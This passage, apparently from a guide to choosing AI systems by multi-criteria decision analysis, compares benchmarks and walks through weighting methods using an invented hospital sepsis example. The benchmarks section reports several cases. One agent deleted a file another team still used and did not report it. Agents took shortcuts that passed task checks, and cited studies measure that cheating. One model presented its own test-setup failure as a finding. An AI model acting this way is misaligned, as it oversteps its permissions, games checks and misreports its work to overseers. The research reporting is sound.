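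NIST advises organisations to document their criteria for selecting metrics, along with the metrics they considered but did not use. An outsider can then check whether a rejected metric would have favoured a different product. The record is more convincing if the deployer writes it before anyone sees the results.

### Counting the same errors twice

Measures of reliability and safety often count the same errors. If the hospital had defined safety as the share of sepsis cases that a tool misses, the results would have been 10% for A, 14% for B and 20% for C, which are the reliability results subtracted from 100%. With five equally weighted criteria, missed cases would then have determined 40% of the total score instead of 20%, although nobody had decided to double their importance.

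Published evaluations have the same problem. DecodingTrust, a set of tests for language models, covers eight characteristics, and its public leaderboard ranks models by their average. As Steinle notes, three of the eight concern robustness to hostile inputs, to misleading examples in the prompt, and to inputs unlike the training data. A plain average therefore gives robustness three-eighths of the weight. In the scores Steinle reproduces for the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 averages 72.5 and GPT-4 averages 69.2. Merging the three robustness results into one changes these averages to 73.1 and 66.8, which nearly doubles GPT-3.5's lead. Their order stays the same, but a closer pair could change places. Steinle also combines and reweights the three results when comparing DecodingTrust with another framework.

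A deployer can check for double counting by asking whether anyone would still care about one metric if the other stayed the same. The hospital's staff would still care about silent faults if every tool caught 90% of cases, because a tool that works well on ordinary days could stop working without anyone noticing, so the two metrics should be counted separately. Similar rankings alone do not show double counting. In the example, C is best and A worst on both privacy and explainability, but sending less data to a vendor and helping clinicians spot mistakes are different benefits.

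### Metrics that are easy to collect

The hospital can count data fields from the vendor's documentation, but the explainability test requires clinicians' time and a carefully prepared set of alerts. A hospital in a hurry might replace the test with a simpler question, such as whether the product displays an explanation at all. If every product does, explainability no longer affects the comparison, even though nobody judged it unimportant.

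A metric that is easy to collect can also be weak. The count of data fields gives a patient's name and a potassium reading equal weight, and doesn't reflect how long the vendor keeps either. A more careful hospital would give directly identifying fields more weight, or count only the fields that the vendor stores. The explainability metric is weak because clinicians who dismissed every alert would be credited with spotting every wrong one. The hospital should therefore also record how many correct alerts clinicians dismiss, and treat a high figure as a reason to distrust the explainability result.

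NIST recommends measuring the most significant risks first, which helps keep easy metrics from using up the testing budget. It also recommends documenting any risks or characteristics that the organisation will not or cannot measure. But a property without a number has no effect on a calculated ranking, so a rough grade from several people who have examined the products, with their reasons, is probably better than a blank.

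### General benchmarks and the deployer's own tasks

Testing every option locally is expensive, so deployers have reason to look for published results first. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can use to compare systems. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on it. But Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

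The approach grew out of Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job*, which proposed choosing tasks people regularly do at work and repeatedly checking how well AI does them. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first full round, in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research planning. Each model had about the same context as a new employee and one attempt per task, with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in that round, the earlier models Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the items Epoch would use to judge an employee's work.

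Hong and colleagues say that benchmarks mislead about work of this kind, partly because they often include only tasks that are easy to grade and partly because developers sometimes train models for the test. In a pilot experiment they describe, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. This mistake would be hard to find with a benchmark that fixes the set-up in advance. Epoch's evaluation shows that the choice of metric also matters, because a model that meets 65% of a task's items still fails the task. The models may have met mainly the easier items, and someone has to find and correct the rest. A deployer that wants to use output without correction should count the tasks that meet every requirement instead of averaging the items.

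A single index can also hide differences that individual benchmarks reveal. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, which is the comparison a software company would want.

A different set of tasks can reverse the ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect the most advanced AI to have the greatest effect, and deliberately left out government. That choice is reasonable for tracking progress, but a town council that relied on the result would be judging a product on work the council does not do.

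Epoch's test is small, so a few tasks could account for much of the 17-point difference, and Epoch graded the work by its own standards. The result is good evidence that a model's index ranking is not enough to predict how well it will do a particular job, but much weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 would do better for another employer. NIST similarly concludes that local evaluation will be necessary, because AI systems in general do not transfer well outside the environment they were trained in.

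General tests are more useful when the differences are very large. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating here means taking a shortcut that passes a task's checks but defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

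Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's work but cheated more often in Gray Swan's scenarios. The three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the vendor does not reliably indicate how an agent will behave.

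A deployer planning to give an agent access to its files could reasonably use these figures to shorten its list of agents. It would still need to test the remaining agents with its own files and permissions, because an average over 25 scenarios does not show how often an agent would cheat in the deployer's work. The hospital has less use for the tracker, since its sepsis tools only raise alerts. It can instead run all four tools on its own patients while hiding the alerts from staff. This would also supply results that a vendor has not provided.

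### How certain the measurements are

Suppose the hospital tests both tools on 200 sepsis cases, 100 from each patient group. A catches 180 (90%), which is reasonably consistent with a true rate of about 85% to 93%. B catches 172 (86%), which is reasonably consistent with a true rate of about 80% to 90%. These ranges overlap, so the hospital cannot be sure that A is more reliable. Testing both tools on the same patients helps, because unusually difficult cases then affect both.

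The fairness results are less certain because each group has only half the cases. If a tool truly caught 86% of cases in both groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4 points. B's measured gap of 3 points and C's of 4 could both come from tools that catch cases equally well in each group. With this sample, the hospital would have little basis for calling B fairer than C.

Rare failures take the most testing to measure. If B let 8 of 1,000 faults pass without a warning, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.6%, so B might miss the 1% floor. The hospital would need to create about 10,000 faults before a result of 0.8% put the whole range below 1%. Software can generate many of these faults cheaply. For D, with a rate of 4%, 1,000 faults are enough to show clearly that it fails.

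The same caution applies to published tables. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. That difference of 3 runs in 1,000 is too small to rank one above the other, but the gap between either rate and 62.8% is large enough to support a ranking.

More data cannot correct a mistake in how a property is measured. Sepsis has no single definitive test, so doctors may disagree about which patients had it, and a larger sample would repeat any consistent error. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people and AI judges can also be unreliable at detecting cheating by AI agents, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can record when an agent takes one. A deployer could do the same by leaving an answer file where the agent can reach it and logging whether the agent opens it.

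### Putting the results on a common scale

The hospital cannot add percentages to data fields, so it converts each result into a score. For option *a* on criterion *i*,

score = 100 × (*x*ᵢ(*a*) − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ(*a*) is the measured result, and worstᵢ and bestᵢ are the worst and best results among the remaining options. The formula also works where lower numbers are better. B sends 12 fields, the worst tool sends 30 and the best sends none, so B's privacy score is 100 × (12 − 30) / (0 − 30) = 60. The example takes the measurements as exact and uses safety only as a floor, which leaves four criteria.

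| Scores in the invented hospital example | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Fairness | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Privacy | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Explainability | 0 | 40 | 100 |

A score of 0 means the worst result among these three tools, which may still be good. C scores 0 on reliability although it catches 80% of cases. The scores also depend on which tools are compared. If the hospital had kept D, A's reliability score would have been 77 and B's 46, so the hospital applies the floor before it calculates any scores.

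The formula assumes that value rises evenly along each scale, so an improvement from 80% to 81% of cases caught counts as much as one from 89% to 90%. This assumption seems reasonable for reliability, since each additional patient matters about equally. It is more doubtful for privacy. Removing the last identifiable field may matter far more than going from 30 fields to 29, because the vendor then receives nothing that identifies a patient.

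The hospital can check the assumption by asking people which number of fields is halfway in value between 30 and 0. If they said 15, that would support the even scale. If they said 5, 5 fields would score 50, and B's 12 fields would score 36 instead of 60. This example uses the even scale for all four criteria.

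## Asking people for weights

A hospital that asks its staff how important privacy is will usually get confident answers that it cannot use as weights. A nurse who rates privacy 9 out of 10 may be picturing a leak of every patient's record, when the tools being compared differ only in how many data fields they send to the vendor. To get a usable weight, the hospital has to tell staff how much the tools differ on privacy and ask how important that difference is.

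### Why a weight needs a range

Scores run from 0 to 100 even when the options are nearly equal, so a trivial difference can look as large as a serious one, and the weight has to correct for this. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives an example of the error that results when the weight doesn't.

A buyer is choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer cares most about price and gives it a weight of 0.7, leaving 0.1 each for fuel economy, performance and style. On a scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0, so the cheapest wins by 7.0 to 3.0. Yet the most expensive car is the best in every other respect and costs only $200 more. When Monat fully adjusts the weights for the range of values on each criterion, the weight for price falls to 0.18 and the most expensive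 car beats the cheapest by 8.2 to 1.8.

The buyer was not wrong to say that price matters most. It would matter a great deal if the cars differed by $10,000.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting builds the range into the question. In the invented hospital example, an analyst asks a panel to imagine a tool with the worst result on every criterion. It catches 80% of sepsis cases, has a gap of 8 points between patient groups, sends 30 identifiable fields to the vendor, and comes with explanations that help clinicians spot only 50% of wrong alerts. The analyst then takes the panel through these steps:

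1. The panel chooses the one result it would most like to raise to the best level available. It picks reliability, from 80% to 90% of cases caught, and the analyst gives that improvement 100 points.
2. The panel chooses the next most valuable improvement and rates it against the first. It gives 60 points to narrowing the gap from 8 points to 3, which means that this is worth 60% as much as the improvement in reliability.
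3. The panel rates the remaining improvements in the same way, and gives 20 points each to privacy and explainability.
4. The analyst divides each number by the total, 200, so that the weights sum to 1.

| Invented hospital example | Worst to best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 80% to 90% of cases caught | 100 | 0.50 |
| Fairness | gap of 8 points to 3 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Privacy | 30 fields to none | 20 | 0.10 |
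| Explainability | 50% to 80% of wrong alerts spotted | 20 | 0.10 |

Safety has no weight here because the hospital uses it only as a floor.

The panel can check these weights by looking at the trade-offs they imply. Ten percentage points of reliability are worth 0.50, so one point is worth 0.05. Sending no identifiable data is worth 0.10, the same as two percentage points of reliability. The analyst can ask whether the panel would accept two more missed cases in every 100 to keep all 30 fields inside the hospital. If the panel refuses, it has given privacy too much weight or reliability too little.

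The weights also have to change if the options do. Suppose A sent 15 fields instead of 30. The move from worst to best would then be half as large, and on the even scale in the example it should get 10 points instead of 20. The four weights would become about 0.53, 0.32, 0.05 and 0.11, even though nobody on the panel had changed their mind about privacy.

The trade-off method derives weights from two tools that the panel judges equally good. The analyst describes one tool that catches 80% of cases with a gap of 3 points, and another with a gap of 8 points. The panel then says what percentage of cases the second tool would have to catch to be as good as the first, with everything else the same. If the answer is 86%, narrowing the gap from 8 points to 3 is worth 6 of the 10 available points of reliability, which agrees with the ratio of 60 to 100. This question is precise but hard to answer.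 In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) put such questions to people comparing jobs, and 35 of the 373 gave an answer implying that a criterion they had chosen themselves, such as salary, was worth nothing.

### Pairwise comparison and the consistency ratio

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, is probably the best-known alternative. The respondent takes the criteria two at a time and says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The analyst enters the ratios in a matrix *A*, with each reverse comparison as the reciprocal, and looks for weights *w* that satisfy

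*Aw* = λ*w*

where λ is the largest number for which such weights exist (the principal eigenvalue).

In a separate case, a respondent compares three criteria and judges the first to be 3 times as important as the second, and the second 3 times as important as the third. To be consistent, the respondent should rate the first 9 times as important as the third, but gives 3 instead. With three criteria, the analyst can find the weights by taking the geometric mean of each row of the comparison matrix (the cube root of the product of its three entries) and dividing each mean by the sum of the means.

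| | First | Second | Third | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.08 | 0.58 |
| Second | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

If the answers were perfectly consistent, λ would equal the number of criteria, *n*. Here λ is about 3.136, so the consistency index, (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1), is about 0.068. The analyst divides this by the random index, the average consistency index for matrices filled in at random, which is 0.58 for three criteria. The resulting consistency ratio is about 0.12, above the usual limit of 0.10, so the analyst would ask the respondent to reconsider. Changing the last answer from 3 to 4 would lower the ratio to about 0.06, although full consistency would require an answer of 9.

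A low ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another. A respondent who reversed every judgement by mistake would get the same ratio, and one who called all the criteria equal without thinking would get a perfect result. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's trade-off questions, all 36 people with perfectly consistent answers gave every criterion equal importance. The ratio also doesn't show whether the respondent had any range in mind, and AHP questions usually don't state one.

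Consistency in a group's combined answers is even weaker evidence, because individual errors can cancel out. Pevcin, Debelak and Hržica (2026), in *Validating an AHP-based decision-support framework for AI adoption in public administration*, collected comparisons from 59 experts, took the geometric mean of each ratio, and found that all the combined matrices had consistency ratios below 0.10. Suppose that a second respondent in the three-criterion case rates the first and second criteria equal, the second and third equal, and the first 3 times the third. That respondent's ratio is also about 0.12, so both respondents fail the test. But the geometric means of their answers are 1.73, 1.73 and 3, which are perfectly consistent because 1.73 × 1.73 is 3. Pevcin and colleagues hold that numerical weights alone cannot make a framework valid, and they also had a panel of 25 experts review the criteria.

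### Best-worst comparison and choice experiments

Comparing every pair becomes tedious as criteria are added, since *n* criteria make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In best-worst comparison, the respondent names the most and least important criteria, then compares the most important with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important. This takes 2*n* − 3 comparisons, or 17 for ten criteria instead of 45. The analyst then computes the weights whose ratios come closest to the answers, usually by minimizing the largest discrepancy.

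Choice experiments avoid asking for numbers at all. Respondents see two hypothetical tools, each with a stated result on every criterion, and pick the one they would prefer. After many such choices, the analyst estimates a coefficient β for each criterion, often with the model

Pr(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−[V(*a*) − V(*b*)]), where V(*a*) = Σ βᵢ*x*ᵢ(*a*).

Each coefficient is the value of one unit, so the analyst multiplies it by the range to get a weight. If the estimates were 0.10 for each extra percentage point of cases caught and 0.12 for each point by which the gap shrinks, the hospital's ranges of 10 and 5 points would give weights of 1.0 and 0.6, the same proportion as the panel's 100 and 60.

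Choosing between two tools resembles an ordinary decision, so this method suits patients and others with no training in decision analysis. But it requires many respondents and careful design. Pöyhönen (1998) notes in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* that the number of levels shown for a criterion can affect how important it appears. The designer should therefore keep that number similar across criteria. For a panel of eight people choosing among three products, swing weighting is more practical.

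### How the question changes the answer

Researchers have tested whether people adjust their weights when the range changes, using an index that equals 1 if people adjust as much as the arithmetic requires and 0 if they do not adjust at all. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Monat reports that the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 for swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for the trade-off method. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) tested two methods and also found too little adjustment, with an average index of 0.34.

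Swing weighting is therefore much better than asking about importance, but it does not remove the problem. In the car example, an index of 0.62 would still leave price with a weight of about 0.51, and the cheapest car would still win, by 5.1 to 4.9. Monat designed that example to produce an error by giving a heavy weight to a criterion on which the options hardly differ, and accepts that incomplete adjustment often leaves the final choice unchanged. A deployer should watch for the same pattern, where a property that everyone calls essential has a very narrow range.

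People may have reasons for not adjusting their weights to the range of options. In *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives in multi-attribute utility measurement?*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight criteria for choosing apartments and sites for natural gas plants. They suggest that the students had their own plausible ranges in mind and saw no reason to change their weights when the list of options changed. Beattie and Baron, who found no adjustment in five of six experiments, speculated that people treat some weights as fixed for moral reasons. This seems quite likely for privacy or fairness. A panel member who refuses to lower the weight of privacy when little privacy is at stake may be asking for a minimum level of privacy, and the analyst should find out.

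Monat would accommodate this habit by setting the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the decision-maker can imagine, rather than the best and worst among the options, and then asking for ordinary importance weights. The hospital might score privacy on a scale from 60 fields to none. The weights would then stay the same if a vendor withdrew. But the panel would still need to be told the range, since someone who imagined a worse leak would give a weight for a different range.

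Splitting a criterion can also change its weight. Suppose the invented hospital divided privacy into the number of fields sent and the time the vendor keeps them. If the panel gave 20 points to each part out of habit, privacy would have 40 points out of 220, and its weight would rise from 0.10 to 0.18. This resembles the double counting of errors described earlier, but it can happen even when the two parts measure different things.

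Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether people give a concern more weight when it is split into more parts. The study used a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. Local residents and university students weighted the same concerns in more and less detailed forms, after instruction meant to prevent this bias. Most students avoided it, but nearly all the residents gave a concern total weight in proportion to the number of parts shown. This is troubling for a deployer that consults the public, because the residents had the most at stake and were more influenced by the form's layout than the students were.

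Pöyhönen found that splitting a criterion lowered its weight for some individuals and raised it for others, a difference that averages over large groups had hidden in earlier studies. Pöyhönen attributes much of the problem to people giving numbers that express only an order of preference. For example, someone might give two criteria 100 and 80, then give a third 50 without meaning that it matters exactly half as much as the first. In the job experiment, 62% of respondents used only multiples of ten for swing weighting.

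If people are mostly giving an order, the analyst can ask only for a ranking and calculate the weights from it. A common formula gives the criterion ranked *i* out of *n* a weight of (1/*n*) × (1/*i* + … + 1/*n*). For four criteria, the weights are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. The hospital panel tied the last two, and averaging their weights gives 0.10 each, which is very close to the result from swing weighting. The match is partly luck, since the formula would give the same weights to a panel that thought fairness almost as valuable as reliability.

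Evidence that people drift towards equal weights is mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007), a study of electric utility employees, models people as starting with equal weights and then adjusting too little. In *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021), 146 students were asked to choose a means of public transport. Their weights drifted less towards equality with AHP and best-worst comparison than with swing weighting, dividing up a fixed number of points, or SMART, where respondents start by giving 10 points to the least important criterion.

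By contrast, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, found no evidence of the drift in published environmental and energy decisions, although only ten of their 61 cases, with 96 sets of weights, suited this test. They did find that how analysts grouped the criteria could substantially influence the weights. When people weight the main headings first and then divide each heading's weight among its criteria, a criterion tends to get more weight if its heading contains fewer of them. A deployer that put reliability alone under "performance" and the other properties together under "ethics" could favour reliability without intending to.

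More unequal weights may not be more accurate. Respondents in the job experiment gave their top criterion about 3.8 times the weight of the next one with AHP, but about 1.4 times with swing weighting. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also tried a version of AHP that kept the same words but changed the numbers behind them. "Strongly more important" stood for a ratio of 5 on the usual scale and 2.33 on the new one, yet people chose the phrase about equally often. With two criteria, a ratio of 5 gives weights of 0.83 and 0.17, while a ratio of 2.33 gives 0.70 and 0.30. Part of what looks like a strong preference therefore comes from the numbers the method's designer assigned to the words.

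The starting point also affects the weights people give. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, found different degrees of bias in SMART, which starts from a low number, and swing weighting, which starts from 100. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, had 336 people use the trade-off method to weight three criteria for choosing an apartment. The results depended on whether people adjusted the most important criterion to match the others or adjusted the others to match the least important. Asking both kinds of question reduced the bias.

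These differences can affect the decision. In the job experiment, 407 participants, mostly students, each named three jobs and picked two to five criteria. They then used all five methods (AHP, direct rating, SMART, swing weighting and the trade-off method). The methods all ranked the same job first for 69% of participants and produced the same full order for 56%. For the other 31%, the recommended job depended on the method used. Nobody can say which recommendation was right because, as Marttunen and colleagues point out, there is no independent measurement of a person's preferences.

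The participants answered alone and could not return to an earlier method, so the results apply more to questionnaires than to meetings with an analyst. Pöyhönen recommends combining methods and letting people revise their answers when the results disagree. Small trials suggested that this helps, but the residents in the lake study kept their bias after instruction, so teaching people about the problem may not be enough. A deployer can at least ask for the weights in two ways, show each person the trade-offs their answers imply, and keep the individual answers as well as any average. If one person gives two criteria weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and another gives 0.2 and 0.8, the average of 0.5 and 0.5 matches neither person's answer. The deployer also has to decide separately whose answers should count.

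### Weights calculated from the data

Some methods avoid these biases by calculating weights from the options' results instead of asking people. They generally give more weight to criteria on which the options differ more.

Minatel, dos Santos and colleagues, in *AHP–Gaussian To Enhance Model Selection Based On Multiple Fairness Criteria*, use one such method to choose among machine-learning models. AHP-Gaussian converts every measure to a scale on which 1 is ideal, then weights each by its standard deviation divided by its mean:

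*g*ᵢ = σᵢ / mean(*x*ᵢ)

Despite the name, it involves no pairwise judgements. Minatel and colleagues value it because it removes "any human factor" from the weighting, which they consider hard to do well by hand. CRITIC, another common method, multiplies the standard deviation by a measure of how little the criterion agrees with the others:

*w*ᵢ ∝ σᵢ × Σⱼ (1 − *r*ᵢⱼ)

where *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between criteria *i* and *j*. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) presents CRITIC as an objective alternative to entering weights directly or comparing pairs.

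The calculation below applies both formulas to the three remaining tools in the invented hospital example. For AHP-Gaussian, it measures privacy as the share of the 30 fields that a tool does not send. For CRITIC, it uses the scores from 0 to 100. The columns may not sum to 1 because of rounding.

| Weights in the invented hospital example | Panel | AHP-Gaussian | CRITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
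| Fairness | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Privacy | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Explainability | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

AHP-Gaussian gives privacy about 16 times the weight of catching sepsis, because the three tools range from sending every field to sending none, while all of them catch at least 80% of cases. CRITIC gives reliability a weight close to the panel's, but for the unrelated reason that reliability correlates negatively with the other criteria: the tools that do well on it do badly on the rest. Neither formula accounts for what happens to a patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed.

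The choice of measures and scales also depends on human judgement. If the hospital measured privacy against a maximum of 60 fields instead of 30, the AHP-Gaussian weight for privacy would fall from 0.75 to 0.50, even though the tools had not changed. Minatel and colleagues chose one measure of predictive performance and four that compare results between groups, and that choice already reflects much of what they wanted from a model.

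Their experiment covered ten datasets and seven learning algorithms, with 32 settings for each algorithm. Models chosen by AHP-Gaussian generally did slightly better than those chosen by adding the five measures with equal weights. With random forests, the measure of equal opportunity between groups averaged 86.4% instead of 85.1%, with almost the same predictive performance. With XGBoost, however, one fairness measure was lower, at 69.9% instead of 71.1%. These results support using the method to choose among many similar versions of a model, when the differences are small and there are too many versions for a person to judge each one sensibly. The experiment did not test whether the weights match anyone's view of what matters.

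Weights should take the spread of the results into account, and swing weighting does this by showing people the range. But two ranges of the same statistical size can differ greatly in value, and only someone who knows what the numbers mean for patients can judge by how much.

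## Combining scores and weights into a ranking

The hospital in the invented example now has a score for each tool on each criterion and a panel's weights for the criteria. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, in which the analyst multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The total for option *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*a*)

where *v*ᵢ(*a*) is the option's score on criterion *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that criterion. A tool that came first on everything would get 100, and one that came last on everything would get 0.

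| Weighted scores in the invented hospital example | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.50 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Fairness | 0.30 | 0 | 30 | 24 |
| Privacy | 0.10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Explainability | 0.10 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 50 | 70 | 44 |

B comes first, although it has the best result only on fairness. The differences between totals are meaningful, but B is not 1.4 times as good as A, because a score of 0 marks only the worst result in the group. With these weights, one percentage point of reliability is worth 5 points of the total. B's better results on fairness, privacy and explainability are worth 40 points, equivalent to eight percentage points of reliability, while B is only four percentage points less reliable than A. A panel member who disagrees with the ranking can dispute whether those better results justify the loss of reliability.

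The arithmetic is easy but needs checking. A UK government guide for analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), includes an example with four policy options. Option C scores 40 on the first criterion in the table of agreed scores, but 80 in the table of totals. The 80 gives C a total of 78.5, close behind the winner's 85. With a score of 40, C's total would be 68.5, and it would no longer overtake the winner when the weights change later in the example.

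### When adding is valid

A weighted sum assumes that the value of an improvement on one criterion does not depend on the results on the others. Decision analysts call this preferential independence. The hospital's panel gave 20 points to an increase from 50% to 80% in the share of wrong alerts that clinicians spot. The sum counts that improvement equally whether a tool gives many wrong alerts or few.

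Suppose each tool raises 300 alerts while 100 patients develop sepsis, with one alert for each case it catches. A gives 210 wrong alerts and C gives 220. The improvement in explanations would help clinicians spot 63 more wrong alerts from A or 66 more from C, so the assumption introduces little error. If the hospital had not fixed the number of alerts, one tool might give 20 wrong alerts and another 220, and the same improvement would help clinicians spot eleven times as many from the second. The hospital would then do better to measure the number of wrong alerts that clinicians act on, which reflects both how many wrong alerts a tool gives and how many of them clinicians spot.

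According to the UK guide, two criteria may not be independent if people asked for a score on one reply that "it depends on" the other. That test is useful, but the guide also calls for criteria with no causal link between them, which is too strict for trustworthiness properties. Noise added for privacy often lowers accuracy, yet a deployer can value privacy and accuracy separately. A deployer that dropped one because of the causal link would remove the conflict it had to decide.

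### What happens if the unsafe tool stays in

If the hospital had kept D, which misses its safety floor, and used the same four criteria and weights, the top of the reliability scale would be D's 93% instead of A's 90%. This would lower the reliability scores of A and B.

| Totals in the invented hospital example | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D excluded by the floor | 50.0 | 70.0 | 44.0 | – |
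| D left in, weights unchanged | 38.5 | 63.1 | 44.0 | 73.0 |
| D left in, reliability re-rated | 43.5 | 60.9 | 38.3 | 76.5 |

D ranks first because the four criteria do not include safety, so its silent faults do not lower its score. A and C also change places, although neither the tools nor the panel's judgments have changed. A change in the order of two options caused by adding or removing another is called rank reversal.

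The cause is the weight for reliability. The panel gave 100 points to an improvement of ten percentage points, but the calculation applied that weight to a range of thirteen. The value of one percentage point of reliability therefore fell from 5 points of the total to about 3.8. This took 11.5 points from A and none from C, which was at the bottom of the reliability scale.

The panel can correct this rank reversal by re-rating the wider move at 130 points. The four weights become about 0.57, 0.26, 0.09 and 0.09, and A is ahead of C again. The correction multiplies the original totals of A, B and C by the same number (200/230), so it restores their original order. But D, the unsafe tool, still leads, and by more than before.

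### Rank reversal in other methods

*The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) traces the discussion of rank reversal to Belton and Gear's 1983 work on AHP. Analysts can use AHP to rate options as well as to weight criteria. In the original version, they divide each option's rating on a criterion by the sum of all options' ratings on that criterion, so every new option reduces the shares of the others.

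Suppose two criteria have equal weight. Option P rates 1 on the first and 4 on the second, and option Q rates 3 and 1. P's shares of each criterion's total are 0.25 and 0.80, and Q's are 0.75 and 0.20, so P leads with an average of 0.525 to Q's 0.475. If the analyst adds an exact copy of P, P's average falls to 0.32 and Q's to 0.36. Q now leads, although the copy added no new information about either option.

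Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the largest rating instead of the sum. P would then lead by 0.67 to 0.63, with or without the copy. Aires and Ferreira credit this change with preventing reversals, but it works only if no new option exceeds the highest existing rating on a criterion. An option rated 1 on the first criterion and 8 on the second would reduce P to 0.42 and Q to 0.56, and Q would lead again. D had the same effect in the hospital example. *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS* examines this problem in another popular method, especially when new options perform very well.

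A more dependable remedy, as Monat suggests, is to fix both ends of every scale without reference to the options. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the UK civil service, calls this a global scale. With a global scale and fixed weights, adding an option cannot change the weighted sum of any other. This is especially useful in a tender, where the buyer may have to set the weights before receiving any bids, without knowing how widely the bids will differ.

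A change of order is sometimes reasonable. Once the panel sees from D that a tool can catch 93% of cases, some members might reasonably become less willing to accept 80%. They should then change their weights and say why, because nobody gets the chance to object when a formula changes the order by itself.

### How other methods treat a very bad result

A weighted sum is a compensatory method, in which enough good results can make up for any bad one. Analysts have developed other methods partly to change this. To see how far they do so, suppose the hospital drops its floor and makes safety a fifth criterion instead. The panel gives 20 points to reducing silent faults from 4% to 0.4%, alongside the 130 for reliability, 60 for fairness and 20 each for privacy and explainability. The weights are then 0.52 for reliability, 0.24 for fairness and 0.08 for each of the other three.

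TOPSIS, short for Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, ranks options by distance. The analyst imagines an ideal option with the best result on every criterion and a worst option with the poorest, then calculates each real option's distance from both, using the weighted scores. The result is

closeness = *d*⁻ / (*d*⁺ + *d*⁻)

where *d*⁺ is the distance from the ideal and *d*⁻ is the distance from the worst. The usual distance formula squares the differences, so one large shortfall hurts more than several small ones with the same sum. However, one outstanding result also helps more, because it takes the option further from the worst point. TOPSIS is therefore still compensatory.

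VIKOR, whose Serbian name refers to multi-criteria optimisation and a compromise solution, uses two measures. The first, *S*, is the sum of an option's weighted shortfalls from the best result on each criterion. The second, *R*, is the largest of those shortfalls. The analyst rescales both so that the best option gets 0 and the worst gets 1, then usually averages them:

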